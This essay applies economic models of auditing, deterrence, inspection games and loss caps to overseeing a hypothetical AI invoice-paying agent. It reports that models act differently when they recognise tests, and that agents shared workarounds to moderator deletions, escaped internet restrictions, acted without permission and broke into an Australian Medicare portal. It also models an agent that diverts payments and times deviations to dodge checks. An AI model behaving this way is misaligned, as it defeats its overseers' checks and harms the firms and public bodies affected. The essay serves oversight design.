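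Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Hobbhahn reports that models took more covert harmful actions when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and fewer when researchers added it. Anthropic found a smaller effect in Claude Opus 4.6. When it suppressed the model's internal signs of test awareness, the model cooperated modestly more often with harmful instructions, while most other results barely changed. Anthropic concluded, in a passage quoted in Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, that the model might assist misuse more often in real use than its tests suggested. But it also offered a more innocent explanation, that asking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case it would ask the same question of real users' requests.

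Some evaluators have already declined to rely on tests that models recognise. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic as saying that it chose not to publish full results from one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often recognised them as tests. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, an outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of another leading model for the same reason.

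An accounts department can probably build more convincing tests than these, because it has thousands of real invoices and can run the agent in its usual software with the payments held back. Before trusting the results, it could mix test invoices with live ones and ask the same model to pick out the tests. If the model succeeds, more tests of the same kind will add little, and the firm will need to check real payments at random or limit what the agent can influence, as Fudenberg and Liang suggest.

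## Setting how often to check

If the agent can recognise tests, the firm has to judge it by its real payments. The chance that a clerk will check a payment may also make the agent more careful, if it responds to consequences. In the earlier cost comparison, the agent's error rate was the same whatever the firm did, so the cheapest policy was to check every invoice or none. If the error rate depends on how often the firm checks, the firm may do better by checking only some invoices.

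### The deterrence condition

Suppose the agent can profit from a deviation, such as sending a payment to an account of its choice. It gains g if nobody catches the deviation and loses b if somebody does. A clerk checks a share a of the invoices and spots a wrong payment with probability q, so the chance of catching a deviation is aq. Honest behaviour is worth 0 to the agent, and a deviation is worth

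(1 − aq)g − aqb.

The agent therefore has no reason to deviate when

a ≥ g / (q(g + b)).

With the clerk's catch rate of 0.9, a gain of 1 and 10,000 invoices a month, the condition gives these figures:

| Loss if caught (b) | Lowest checking rate that deters | Checks a month | Cost a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1.1% | 111 | $333 |
| 9 | 11% | 1,111 | $3,333 |
| 1 | 56% | 5,556 | $16,667 |
| 0 | No rate is enough | | |

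An agent with b = 0 has nothing to lose by deviating. Even if the clerk checks every invoice, one deviation in ten goes undetected, so the agent still gains on average. Checking every invoice deters the agent only if b is at least a ninth of g.

The condition assumes that the agent loses its gain when the clerk catches it, as it would if the firm stopped the payment. But an agent that skims has already saved the effort, and keeps that gain even if it is caught. The condition then becomes aqb ≥ g, which requires a checking rate of 12% when b is 9 and can't be met when b is 1. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses this form for organisations deciding whether to obey data rules. An organisation complies if compliance costs less than the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty and the accompanying loss.

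### What an AI agent has to lose

An employee caught diverting payments may lose their job, their reputation and perhaps their liberty. For an AI agent, the most direct equivalent is a change to its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats penalties this way. It calls an agent "incentivized" toward a behaviour only when training makes that behaviour more likely, so the agent doesn't need to think about rewards. A firm that licenses an agent from a vendor can't impose this penalty itself, because only the vendor can retrain the agent.

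The firm can still threaten to remove the agent, which deters an agent that values something it gets by staying and behaving well. If the agent values only the money it can divert, honest service is worth nothing to it, so it will deviate at some point, and the threat mostly affects when. Suppose the agent could divert a $400 payment today and expects a chance at a $50,000 payment next month, and the firm checks 10% of invoices. Diverting the $400 gains the agent $364 on average but carries a 9% risk of removal before an opportunity worth about $45,500, so it will pay the small bill correctly and wait for the large one.

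In either case, the checking rate that matters is the one the agent acts on, which may differ from the true one. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), a theoretical paper on people who game automated decisions, derives a simple deterrence threshold for an audit that the principal commits to and those people can observe. If the audit is hidden, they respond to their own estimate of it, and a low estimate weakens deterrence. The firm can tell its agent about the checks in its instructions, but should then test whether the agent's behaviour changes. If it doesn't, the firm should set b to zero in its planning and treat checks only as a way to find errors.

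### The inspection game

A checking rate of 11% deters an agent with b = 9 from ever deviating, so if the agent also makes no honest mistakes, the clerk finds nothing in 1,111 checks a month. A manager who sees this will be tempted to give the clerk other work. If the agent expects the manager to do so, it will start deviating again. Game theorists call this the inspection game, and its outcome depends on whether the firm can commit to a checking rate.

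If the firm can commit to a checking rate, it announces one just above 11% and keeps to it. Each invoice then costs about $1.33, which is $1 for the agent plus 33 cents for checks. The rate has to be slightly above the threshold because the agent is indifferent at the threshold itself. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) designs audit policies under the pessimistic assumption that agents settle on the equilibrium worst for the principal. It leaves open the problem of imperfect checks, such as those by a clerk who misses one error in ten.

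Without commitment, no fixed choice by either side lasts. If the firm never checks, the agent deviates every time. The firm then wants to check everything, which makes the agent behave, and the firm wants to stop checking again. In the only equilibrium both sides act at random, each at a rate that leaves the other indifferent. The firm checks 11% of invoices. The agent deviates on a share d of them, where the cost of a check equals the loss it prevents:

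c = d × q × L, so d = c / (qL) = 3/360, or 0.83%.

This is the same error rate, 0.83%, above which checking was worth its cost in the earlier comparison. In that comparison the agent's error rate was fixed, but here the agent's own incentives bring it to that level. If the agent deviated less often, the firm would stop checking and the agent could get away with more. If it deviated more often, the firm would check everything and the agent would have to stop.

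An invoice now costs the firm $4.33, the same as if it never checked and accepted the 0.83% error rate. Commitment would save the firm $3.00 an invoice, or $30,000 a month. The saving is smaller if the agent also makes honest mistakes, because these give the firm a reason to keep checking. If the agent gets 0.5% of invoices wrong by accident, it can add deviations only until the total error rate reaches 0.83%, and commitment then saves $1.20 an invoice. If honest mistakes alone exceed 0.83%, the firm wants to check everything anyway and doesn't need to commit.

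In equilibrium, a harsher penalty doesn't reduce deviations, because the deviation rate depends on the firm's costs and the checking rate depends on the agent's. Raising b from 9 to 99 lets the firm cut its checking rate from 11% to 1.1%, but the agent still deviates 0.83% of the time. Reducing the cost of a check from $3 to $1, however, would lower the deviation rate to 0.28%.

Agarwal and colleagues find the same pattern when the checker is also an AI model. They study a solver, which produces answers, and an auditor, which decides whether to challenge them. In equilibrium the solver behaves well with probability

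(reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + penalty for a false alarm).

This formula does not include the solver's own penalties. With a reward of 360 for a catch, an audit cost of 3 and no penalty for false alarms, it gives 99.17%, which matches the firm's result.

A firm can commit to checking in several ways. Software could draw a random sample of invoices each day and hold those payments until a clerk enters a result, so that skipping the checks would delay payments to suppliers. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, mention regulation as another source of commitment, and note that an inspector who deals with many agents can commit to inspecting a fixed share of them each period. The invoice firm is in a similar position, since anyone can verify whether the clerk checked about 1,100 invoices last month.

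### Heavier penalties and rarer checks

With commitment, a harsher penalty does save money. In the table of checking rates, raising b from 9 to 99 cuts the cost of checks by nine tenths without weakening deterrence. The reasoning goes back to the economist Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime, in which, as Agarwal and colleagues summarise it, someone deciding whether to break a rule compares what they would gain with how likely they are to be caught and how harsh the penalty would be. Harsher penalties and more frequent checks can therefore substitute for each other. A fine costs little to impose and an inspector has to be paid, so the cheapest policy seems to be an enormous penalty with hardly any checks.

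This works badly for training an AI agent. Reading about a fine may deter a person, but training works mainly through penalties the agent actually receives. If b were 999, the firm could deter a fully informed agent with 11 checks a month. But suppose the agent doesn't know this and diverts 1% of payments, or 100 a month. The clerk would catch it only about once every ten months. Until the first catch, every deviation would succeed, and training might reinforce the behavior.

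Large penalties also fall on agents that make honest mistakes or are falsely accused. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* describes an "over-penalization trap" that appears once audits cost money and sometimes lead to false accusations, and it caps the severity of penalties in part of its analysis. A larger penalty also gives the invoice agent more reason to pass difficult bills to a clerk.

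Agarwal and colleagues apply Becker's approach differently, treating alignment as the design of an equilibrium between the solver and the auditor. Stronger penalties make the solver more reliable, which leaves the auditor with fewer errors to catch and less reason to check. The equilibrium is also generally unstable, because both models learn gradually and may keep overshooting it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore use a controller that adjusts both models' rewards during training.

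They tried this on programming problems, using a small language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, as both solver and auditor. The solver either wrote code or declined to answer, and the auditor either accepted the code or wrote a test meant to expose a bug. After each round of training, the controller chose among eight sets of rewards, favouring those that had led to good results on separate problems. It scored correct code highest and undetected bugs lowest, and scored declining to answer above giving a wrong answer.

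With the changing rewards, wrong code fell from 62% to 29% of the solver's responses to new problems, counting those in which it declined to answer. With either of two fixed sets of rewards, or with a solver trained alone, the figure ended at about 60%. On 400 problems from a different benchmark, the solver trained with changing rewards gave wrong code 57% of the time, compared with 84% under one of the fixed sets. But it declined much more often, solved fewer problems than the solver trained with that fixed set, and scored worse than the original model on the experimenters' own measure of value. Each method had only one training run. Programming also suits the approach unusually well because running the code shows whether it works, whereas a firm can't so easily determine whether its agent should have queried an odd bill.

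### Why an optimal contract may not exist

There may be no best policy if checking less often and offering larger rewards always costs less. *Clause for Concern*, by Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, proves this for contracts with random inspection. In their model, the principal gets a free but rough signal of the agent's work and can pay for a second opinion. For example, a buyer of AI-written code can see for free whether it compiles, and can hire an expert to read it. The principal announces in advance how often it will seek the second opinion and what it will pay after each result.

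In one of the paper's examples, careful work costs the agent 1 and is worth 2 to the principal, while careless work costs nothing and is worth nothing. The principal can tell them apart only by inspecting, which costs it 1. If it always inspects and pays 1 for careful work, it ends up with 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. It does better by inspecting at random and paying only when an inspection finds careful work.

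| Chance of inspection | Payment after a good result | Agent's expected pay | Principal's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 10 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 0.99 |

Halving the chance of inspection and doubling the payment leaves the agent's expected pay unchanged and halves the inspection cost. Repeating this brings the profit closer to 1, but the principal can never reach it, because with no inspections the agent would have no reason to work carefully. Garbuz and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the principal would need costly inspections to get the best result. They call the near-optimal contracts impractical. As the contracts get closer to the optimum, the payment grows without limit and the chance of receiving it approaches zero, so the principal would run out of money and any risk-averse agent would refuse.

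They show that either of two restrictions makes a best contract possible again. The first is that the principal cannot commit to a rate of inspection, so it inspects only when that is worthwhile at the time. The second is that the principal cannot pay more for inspected work than for uninspected work. Under the second restriction, the principal in the example would have to pay the larger bonus on every uninspected job as well, so checking less often would no longer save money. It would go back to inspecting every job and making no profit.

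A developer who trains an agent with points can't run out of them, so no budget stops this drift towards huge rewards and rare checks. The developer has to set a limit, and how often the agent needs feedback to learn is probably a better guide to it than the cost of checking.

### Where to aim the checks

So far every invoice has had the same chance of a check. A more selective policy could follow Robert Townsend's 1979 model of costly state verification, in which a lender finances a business whose profits only the owner can see, but can pay to verify them. The owner might gain by reporting too little, but never by reporting too much, so the lender verifies only low reports. All unverified reports must lead to the same repayment, because otherwise the owner would always choose the one with the lowest repayment. The result resembles an ordinary loan, in which the lender examines the books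 only if the borrower claims they can't repay.

For the invoice firm, this means checking payments to new or changed accounts, because an agent that wants to divert money gains nothing by paying a supplier's usual account. If 5% of invoices, or 500 a month, involve a new or changed account, checking all of them costs $1,500, less than half the $3,333 for checking 11% of all invoices. Checking every possible diversion also deters an agent with far less to lose, since b has to be only a ninth of g instead of nine times g.

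These checks won't reveal whether the agent skims bills from regular suppliers. A skimming agent gains by reporting that the quantities match without comparing them, and it can do that on any invoice. The firm would still need some random checks to catch this skimming and any ways of diverting money that it hasn't thought of.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives an auditing example of how much a uniform check can miss. An auditor inspects 8 of an organisation's 20 controls each year and spots a fault in an inspected control 80% of the time. The chance of finding a particular fault is 32% in one audit and 69% over three. If the auditor knew enough to always include the faulty control, the first audit would have an 80% chance of finding the fault.

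Sometimes the agent's task is to recommend one of several options, such as a supplier for a new part, and the principal must decide which options to inspect. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) studies a model in which the agent knows each option's value to the principal but has its own preferences and may lie. The principal can pay to inspect any option or choose one without inspecting it.

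Neither relying on the agent nor searching alone is always good enough. Suppose one supplier in 100 would save the firm $1,000, the others would save nothing, and an inspection costs $50. Searching alone would take about 50 inspections on average, which would cost more than the firm would save. If the firm instead asks the agent for one proposal, inspects it and accepts it only if the saving is real, an agent that prefers having any proposal accepted to having none accepted will name the right supplier, and the firm will keep $950. But if an inspection cost $2,000, even one would cost more than the saving, and the firm should just pick the supplier that looks best on average.

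When consulting the agent is free, the better of two simple policies earns the principal at least a third of what the best possible policy would: asking for a single proposal and inspecting it, or ignoring the agent. This guarantee is low, but it holds even when the principal doesn't know what the agent wants. If all inspections cost the same, it rises to a half.

### Random checks and scheduled reviews

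If a firm checks the first hundred invoices every morning, its agent has more reason to be careful with those than with the rest. Varas and colleagues studied when inspections should be unpredictable and when a fixed schedule is better. In their model, a company's product is either good or bad, and the company's hidden effort makes the product more likely to become or stay good. Inspections reveal the current quality to the public, and the company profits from a good reputation.

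With scheduled inspections, the company's incentive to work is strong just before each inspection and weak just after, so inspections must be frequent enough to motivate it even when the incentive is weakest. With random inspections at a constant rate, the expected wait until the next one is always the same. The incentive therefore stays constant, and the inspector doesn't have to inspect more often than necessary.

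The paper's incentive condition lets us calculate how many inspections random timing saves. An inspection t months away has a weight of e^(−(r+λ)t) in the company's incentives, where r is the rate at which the company discounts future profits and λ is the rate at which quality changes. To keep the company at full effort, the expected weight of the next inspection must always stay above a threshold. If, for illustration, r + λ is 0.5 a month and the threshold is 0.5, scheduled reviews must come at least every 1.4 months. Random inspections need to come only every 2 months on average, so about 30% fewer are needed.

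Random inspections are less useful for learning than scheduled ones, because one may come soon after another, when little can have changed. If the inspector mainly wants information and the company needs little motivation, scheduled inspections are best. Varas and colleagues give the example of aircraft, which American rules require to be checked after a set number of flight hours. When both information and motivation matter, the best policy can combine scheduled and random inspections. A company that has just been inspected gets a "holiday" with no checks. When the holiday ends, the inspector examines some of the companies and inspects the rest at random times.

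An invoice agent's payments differ from product quality in this model because care taken over one invoice does nothing for the next. This strengthens the case for random checks, since an agent that could predict them could safely deviate on all the invoices that would go unchecked. The firm should decide whether to check each invoice only after the agent has finished with it, so that nothing the agent sees reveals which ones the clerk will check. Scheduled reviews suit facts that change slowly or at known times, such as whether the agent still reads each supplier's layout correctly after the agent's vendor updates it.

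Results differ in other models. Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational enforcement*, found that predictable inspections could achieve maximum compliance when the agent can also report its own violations. The inspector suspends inspections while the agent admits to a problem. Wong (2022), in *Dynamic Monitoring Design*, let the principal choose the type of monitoring as well as its timing. The best monitoring was randomly timed and designed to detect bad news that would end the relationship at once, and it became rarer and more precise over time. A fixed schedule is therefore hard to rule out in general, but a firm mainly worried about deviation on individual payments has good reason to randomise.

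### Evidence from people under inspection

These models predict that people behave better when checks are more likely. Benjamin Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested this in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money. After the money had been awarded but before construction began, he told a randomly selected group of villages that the chance of a government audit of their project had risen from about 4% to 100%. The auditors would read out their findings at an open village meeting.

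Olken measured theft by comparing what each village claimed to have spent on its road with an estimate of what the road had cost. Engineers dug samples from the finished roads to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel they contained, and his team surveyed local prices and wages. On average, about 24% of the money was missing. Guaranteeing an audit reduced that share by about eight percentage points, which the working-paper version of *Monitoring Corruption* describes as more than enough to justify the cost of the audits. Inviting more villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money had little average effect.

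Even when an audit was certain, almost 20% of the money was missing. This may be because, under the deterrence condition, checking 100% of the time achieves little if the catch rate or the penalty is low. The auditors mostly found procedural faults and seldom found anything that would prove a crime, and prosecutions were rare. Officials in audited villages also gave more project jobs to their relatives, perhaps replacing one form of corruption with another.

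People vary in how they respond to monitoring. *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) reports an experiment that varied how closely a call centre monitored its staff. A significant fraction behaved as "rational cheaters" who shirk when it benefits them. According to a summary by Innovation Growth Lab, many others did not take advantage of weaker monitoring, and those who did tended to see the employer as unfair or uncaring. The summary reports a 78% difference between the two groups' responses, measured by the ratio of bad calls to good ones.

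Monitoring can also make people less willing to cooperate. In a 2006 laboratory experiment by Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld, one participant decided how much to do for another, who could impose a minimum beforehand. Many did less when the other person imposed the minimum, apparently because they took it as a sign of distrust. *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* describes a field experiment in which researchers hired students to identify euro coins. Monitoring improved the quality of their work only when mistakes brought harsh penalties, but it made them substantially less punctual whether or not the penalties were harsh. About 10% of the students stole, and monitoring did not change that.

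Some of this probably applies to AI agents. Olken's audits show that frequent checks don't make up for checks that find little or have no consequences, and the deterrence condition implies the same for any agent. The jobs for relatives and the lost punctuality fit Holmström and Milgrom's prediction that pressure on one part of a job affects the others, so the firm should occasionally measure things it doesn't reward.

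The hidden harm of distrust is harder to apply to AI agents, because it depends on how people feel about being controlled. An invoice agent has no village meeting to face and no employer to resent. A language model trained on human writing might imitate such reactions, but these studies can't show whether any model does. Until someone finds that an agent works less well when told about checks, a firm has little reason to check less out of concern for how the agent will react.

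The call-centre result could mislead a firm more seriously, because copies of one AI agent are likely to respond alike. When the call-centre employer relaxed its monitoring, it lost only what opportunistic employees took, since the others kept working properly. If an AI agent exploits weaker checks at all, it may do so on all 10,000 invoices.

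## Limiting the possible loss before approving the delegation

If the agent paid all 10,000 invoices wrongly and nobody noticed, the firm would lose $4 million in a month. The calculations so far make this look very unlikely, but they depend on an estimate of the error rate or a guess about the agent's goals, and either could be wrong. Before approving the delegation, the firm should decide how much it is willing to lose and make sure the arrangement keeps the loss within that amount.

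### Three kinds of limit

A principal can limit its expected loss, the average across all possible outcomes. It can limit the probability of losing more than a given amount. Or it can set a hard cap that the loss can't exceed, whatever the agent does.

Suppose the firm sets one limit of each kind on its monthly losses and considers two agents, neither of which it would check. Agent A makes scattered errors on 0.5% of invoices. Agent B makes them on only 0.2%, but each month it has a 1% chance of a failure that costs $1 million, such as sending the largest supplier's payment to the wrong account.

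| Limit | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss of at most $25,000 | $20,000: passes | $18,000: passes |
| At most a 0.1% chance of losing over $100,000 | Almost no chance: passes | 1% chance: fails |
| No possible loss over $500,000 | $4 million possible: fails | $4 million possible: fails |

Agent B costs less on average than Agent A, but has an 11% chance of causing the $1 million failure within a year. Agent A fails only the hard cap. It would have to make 250 errors, five times its average, to lose $100,000, but nothing except its good behaviour prevents it from making 10,000. A low error rate can't satisfy a hard cap, which requires something outside the agent to make a larger loss impossible.

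A limit on expected loss suits losses that the firm can absorb, since good and bad months average out. A firm that a $1 million loss would bankrupt can't rely on that averaging. It could limit the probability of such a loss instead, but it would have to know that probability. To be 95% confident that a failure happens in fewer than 1% of months, it would need about 300 months without one, or 25 years. If the agent might be opposed to the firm, the firm may not be able to estimate the probability from past months, and only a hard cap gives real protection.

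### The loss before discovery

Suppose the firm will stop the agent as soon as a clerk finds a wrong payment. Each time the agent makes an error, the clerk finds it with probability aq. Otherwise the firm is back where it started, with one more error to pay for. If M is the average number of errors up to and including the first one that the clerk finds, then

M = 1 + (1 − aq)M, so M = 1/(aq).

With a checking rate of 5% and a catch rate of 0.9, M is about 22 errors, which cost about $8,900. This figure counts the last error as a loss, although the clerk may stop that payment in time. The loss could be larger. The chance that the clerk has found nothing after n errors is (1 − aq)ⁿ, so the 95th percentile is 66 errors, or $26,400.

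The firm can use the formula without knowing the error rate p or what the agent wants. A skimming agent makes 22 errors in about two days and a careful agent takes about two weeks, but the firm loses the same amount on average before it finds an error. The agent can't raise this average by choosing when to err, provided that it can't predict which payments the clerk will check or which errors the clerk will miss. An opposed agent might stop before anyone catches it, but that would only lower the average.

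At this checking rate, a firm that stopped its agent after every finding would stop a careful agent about twice a month. It should still stop the agent after a single finding if the error is one that a sound agent never makes, such as paying an account that isn't on file. For ordinary errors, it could wait for a third finding, which comes after an average of 3/(aq) errors, or about 67.

The largest loss that a principal accepts before it discovers a failure and stops it is its loss budget, B. To keep the average loss L/(aq) within the budget, the firm needs

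a ≥ L/(qB).

To have a 95% chance of staying within the budget, it needs a rate nearly three times as high.

| Loss budget | Checking rate to keep the average loss within it | Checking rate for a 95% chance of staying within it |
|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | 11% | 29% |
| $8,000 | 5.6% | 15% |
| $20,000 | 2.2% | 6.5% |
| $40,000 | 1.1% | 3.3% |

With a $20,000 budget, the higher rate costs about $1,900 a month and the lower one $667. If deterring the agent takes a higher rate than either of these, the firm should use that rate. Checking cannot meet an average budget below $444, because a clerk who checks everything still misses one error in ten.

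### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that the firm can act on each check before the agent makes its next error, but copies of an agent can make many errors at once. Suppose an update causes every copy to misread the new layout of one supplier's bills, and the copies pay 300 of them overnight. By the time a clerk checks the first one in the morning, the firm has lost $120,000.

The clerk's misses may also share a cause. A catch rate of 90% could mean that the clerk overlooks one error in ten at random, or that the clerk recognises nine kinds of error and always misses the tenth. In the second case, checks would never reveal the tenth kind, and the loss would grow until a supplier complained.

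Agents may help one another avoid discovery. Fortune (2026) describes AI agents, apparently OpenAI's, that left messages on a German wiki. When the moderators began deleting the pages, one agent posted a workaround for the others.

Late discovery is another way to exceed the budget. If the firm takes D days to act on a finding and the agent handles v invoices a day, the average loss becomes

L × (1/(aq) + p × v × D).

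A skimming agent makes about ten errors a day, so a week's delay adds $28,000 to the original $8,900.

A principal can set a time limit for responding to a concern. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing in its monitoring. If the alert involves a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule is useful because it limits how long the activity continues while people debate what happened. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

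Finally, the first error may be large enough to ruin the firm. If the agent diverts a $1 million payment, a 5% checking rate gives the firm a 4.5% chance of stopping it. Random checks can limit a series of losses that are each small compared with the budget. When a single loss could be large, the firm has to check every case or not let the agent decide.

### Limiting the cases an AI can influence

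Fudenberg and Liang work out how much a principal can protect itself by restricting an AI's influence when it can't tell whether the AI is lying. In their example, the risky treatment works for 40% of patients. Treating a patient it works for is worth 1, treating any other patient is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0. The principal treats a group if the AI reports that the treatment works for at least half of it, and rejects any report that contradicts the known 40%.

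With the attribute that splits patients into groups of 40% and 60%, the designer gets an average of 0.4 per patient if the AI is helpful. If the AI is hostile and selects the wrong 60% for treatment, the average is −0.6. A designer who ignores the AI does best by treating nobody, which yields 0, because treating everyone would yield 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2.

The designer could instead give the AI an attribute that singles out slightly less than 20% of patients. To get the rest treated, a hostile AI would have to claim that at least half of them need treatment. That would be more than 40% of all patients, so the designer would know the claim was false. The AI can then influence only whether the small group is treated, which is worth 0.2 at best and −0.2 at worst.

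The worst case depends heavily on the size of the group. If the group made up 20% of patients, the AI could get the other 80% treated instead. As few as a quarter of those patients might need the treatment, so the worst case would fall to −0.4.

Fudenberg and Liang call these choices the trust point (0.4 at best, −0.6 at worst), the hedge point (0.2 and −0.2) and the distrust point (0 in both cases). The best choice depends on how much weight the designer puts on the worst case. One can think of this weight as the probability that the AI is misaligned.

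| Weight on the worst case | Trust | Hedge | Distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 40% | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 60% | −0.20 | −0.04 | 0 |

Moving from hedging to trust raises the best case by 0.2 but lowers the worst case by 0.4, so trust is best when the weight on the worst case is below one third. Hedging is best when the weight is between one third and one half, and distrust is best when it is higher.

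The hedge point is useful only in groups where between one third and two thirds of the patients need treatment. If fewer do, a hostile AI's lies can have less effect. When an attribute singles out 1% of patients, as in the earlier case, the AI can add or subtract at most 0.01 per patient. The designer can then choose the group's size according to how much harm it will accept. If 30% of patients need treatment and the designer will accept mistreating at most 10%, it should single out no more than 10%.

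This worst case is very pessimistic, because it assumes that the AI knows exactly who needs treatment and uses that to do as much harm as possible. The example also assumes that a wrong treatment does as much harm as a right one does good, which isn't true of payments. Unchecked delegation beats using staff only if fewer than 1.75% of payments are wrong. If a hostile agent would pay a whole group of invoices wrongly, the firm should therefore delegate that group only if it thinks the chance of hostility is below 1.75%. Limiting the group to 100 invoices a month would limit the damage to about $40,000 a month, as long as no single payment can cost more than $400.

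### Caps, reversals and stages

The firm can put a hard cap on its loss by combining a spending limit with a deadline for detecting diverted payments. Suppose its bank lets the agent pay at most $5,000 a day to accounts that the firm hasn't paid before, and a clerk reviews all of those payments within three days. An agent that diverts everything it can to a new account then gets no more than $15,000. Without the deadline, it could take $150,000 in a month. If the bank limited only the size of each payment, the agent could split a large diversion into many small ones.

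The bank should enforce the limit, since the agent might be able to change a setting in the firm's own software. The firm should also limit the agent's permissions. If the agent can edit the supplier list, it may be able to make a new account look like an old one, so it should have read-only access.

OpenAI (2026) proposes a stricter cap on permissions in *Managing frontier AI risk*, arguing that developers should train their most advanced models without live internet access. OpenAI also says it looks for gaps in its isolated environments by having its strongest models try to break out. Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* includes a report that an OpenAI agent got through such a gap in the company's internet restrictions in September and queried a public chatbot.

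Making actions reversible reduces the loss L itself. If the agent approves payments when bills arrive but the bank releases the money on the due date, a clerk who finds a fault in the meantime can cancel every affected payment. With the misread layout, staff could redo all 300 invoices for about $2,400, and the firm would avoid losing $120,000. But the firm can't take back a supplier's bank details once an agent has sent them to an outsider, so a person should approve that kind of action in advance.

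The firm could also release the agent in stages. If the agent handles 500 invoices in its first month, at $400 each, the firm can lose at most $200,000, and the firm may discover faults that its tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed in ways that earlier evaluations hadn't captured when a few employees used it. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring from those failures, then restored access to a limited group. It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release.

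A small stage can still miss a rare fault. A fault that affects one invoice in 1,000 has only a 39% chance of appearing among the first 500.

### Stopping to ask

An agent can also limit the loss by asking a person for help when it is unsure. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies when this works. In its model, the agent makes a long series of decisions, and some mistakes are irreparable. The payoff from each decision is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, so the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these payoffs. For example, an invoice agent with a 99.99% chance of avoiding catastrophe on each invoice has only a 37% chance of processing 10,000 invoices without one.

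The agent can consult a mentor, but only a limited number of times. The guarantee depends on two main assumptions:

- What is safe in one case is nearly as safe in a similar case, so the agent can apply an answer more than once.
- The mentor's way of deciding is simple enough that an agent could learn it in an ordinary setting where mistakes are recoverable.

Under these conditions, Plaut and colleagues give a method that makes the agent almost as safe as the mentor over a long enough series of decisions, while the share on which it asks for help falls towards zero. They also prove that, without the second assumption, an agent must in general keep asking for help at a steady rate or it will almost certainly cause a catastrophe.

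The guarantee compares the agent with the mentor, so it offers little protection if the clerk would also have paid the false bill. It describes what happens as the series grows indefinitely, and doesn't establish how safe the agent will be over any particular 10,000 invoices. It also assumes that the agent follows the method, which a model built to complete tasks may not do. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Zvi quotes, OpenAI dropped its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model went ahead without asking the user's permission.

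For known dangers, the firm shouldn't rely on the agent to ask. The payment system can hold every bill with changed bank details until a clerk approves it. The agent's questions are more useful for unusual cases that nobody thought to write a rule for.

### The Medicare portal: a limit that failed

In June 2026, during an internal test, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending bypassed restrictions and opened files on an Australian government website. The site publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's universal health insurance programme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says this may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* summarises documents released to the Australian parliament in November, which show how long the news took to reach the people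 responsible.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident, after a review of old records |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a government address meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | The agency that runs Medicare reads the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline |
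| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |

OpenAI took 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it. It attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that it was better to inform people even with partial information. The government's own systems had missed the breach, and Kwon agreed that it might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI hadn't sent the email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports.

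The known harm was small, mostly because the portal didn't hold any patient records. The agent saw unpublished statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records. Neither the limits on the agent nor the speed of discovery would have prevented a much larger loss. If the invoice agent had skimmed for the 88 days between the breach and the portal's closure, it would have made about 880 wrong payments, costing $352,000.

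Late discovery also made the investigation expensive. By October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search its records for similar incidents, and it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide.

### Who pays when a limit fails

The Australian agency had not delegated anything to OpenAI, but its staff still had to investigate the breach and shut down the portal. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent's actions broke no current law and that OpenAI is not expected to face consequences. A principal that isn't held responsible for harm to outsiders has little reason to count it in its loss budget, so it will tend to check the agent too little.

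Australia plans to change these incentives. In November its government accepted all the recommendations of a review into the breach. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that AI companies will have to disclose misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, and that a new regulator will have the power to impose significant penalties. The government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027. Companies that report promptly are likely to get some protection from penalties. This seems sensible, because a company that expects to be punished for every breach it reports has a reason not to look for breaches.

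The invoice firm can settle some of these questions by contract, but a refund also gives it less reason to check. Suppose the agent's vendor agrees to refund 80% of every wrong payment. The firm's own loss per error falls from $400 to $80, so checking saves it money only when the error rate is above 4.2%, up from 0.83%. A skimming agent gets 3% of invoices wrong, so the firm would leave it unchecked, and the vendor would pay an average of $9.60 an invoice in refunds. A sensible vendor would require the firm to check a minimum share of invoices or do the checking itself.

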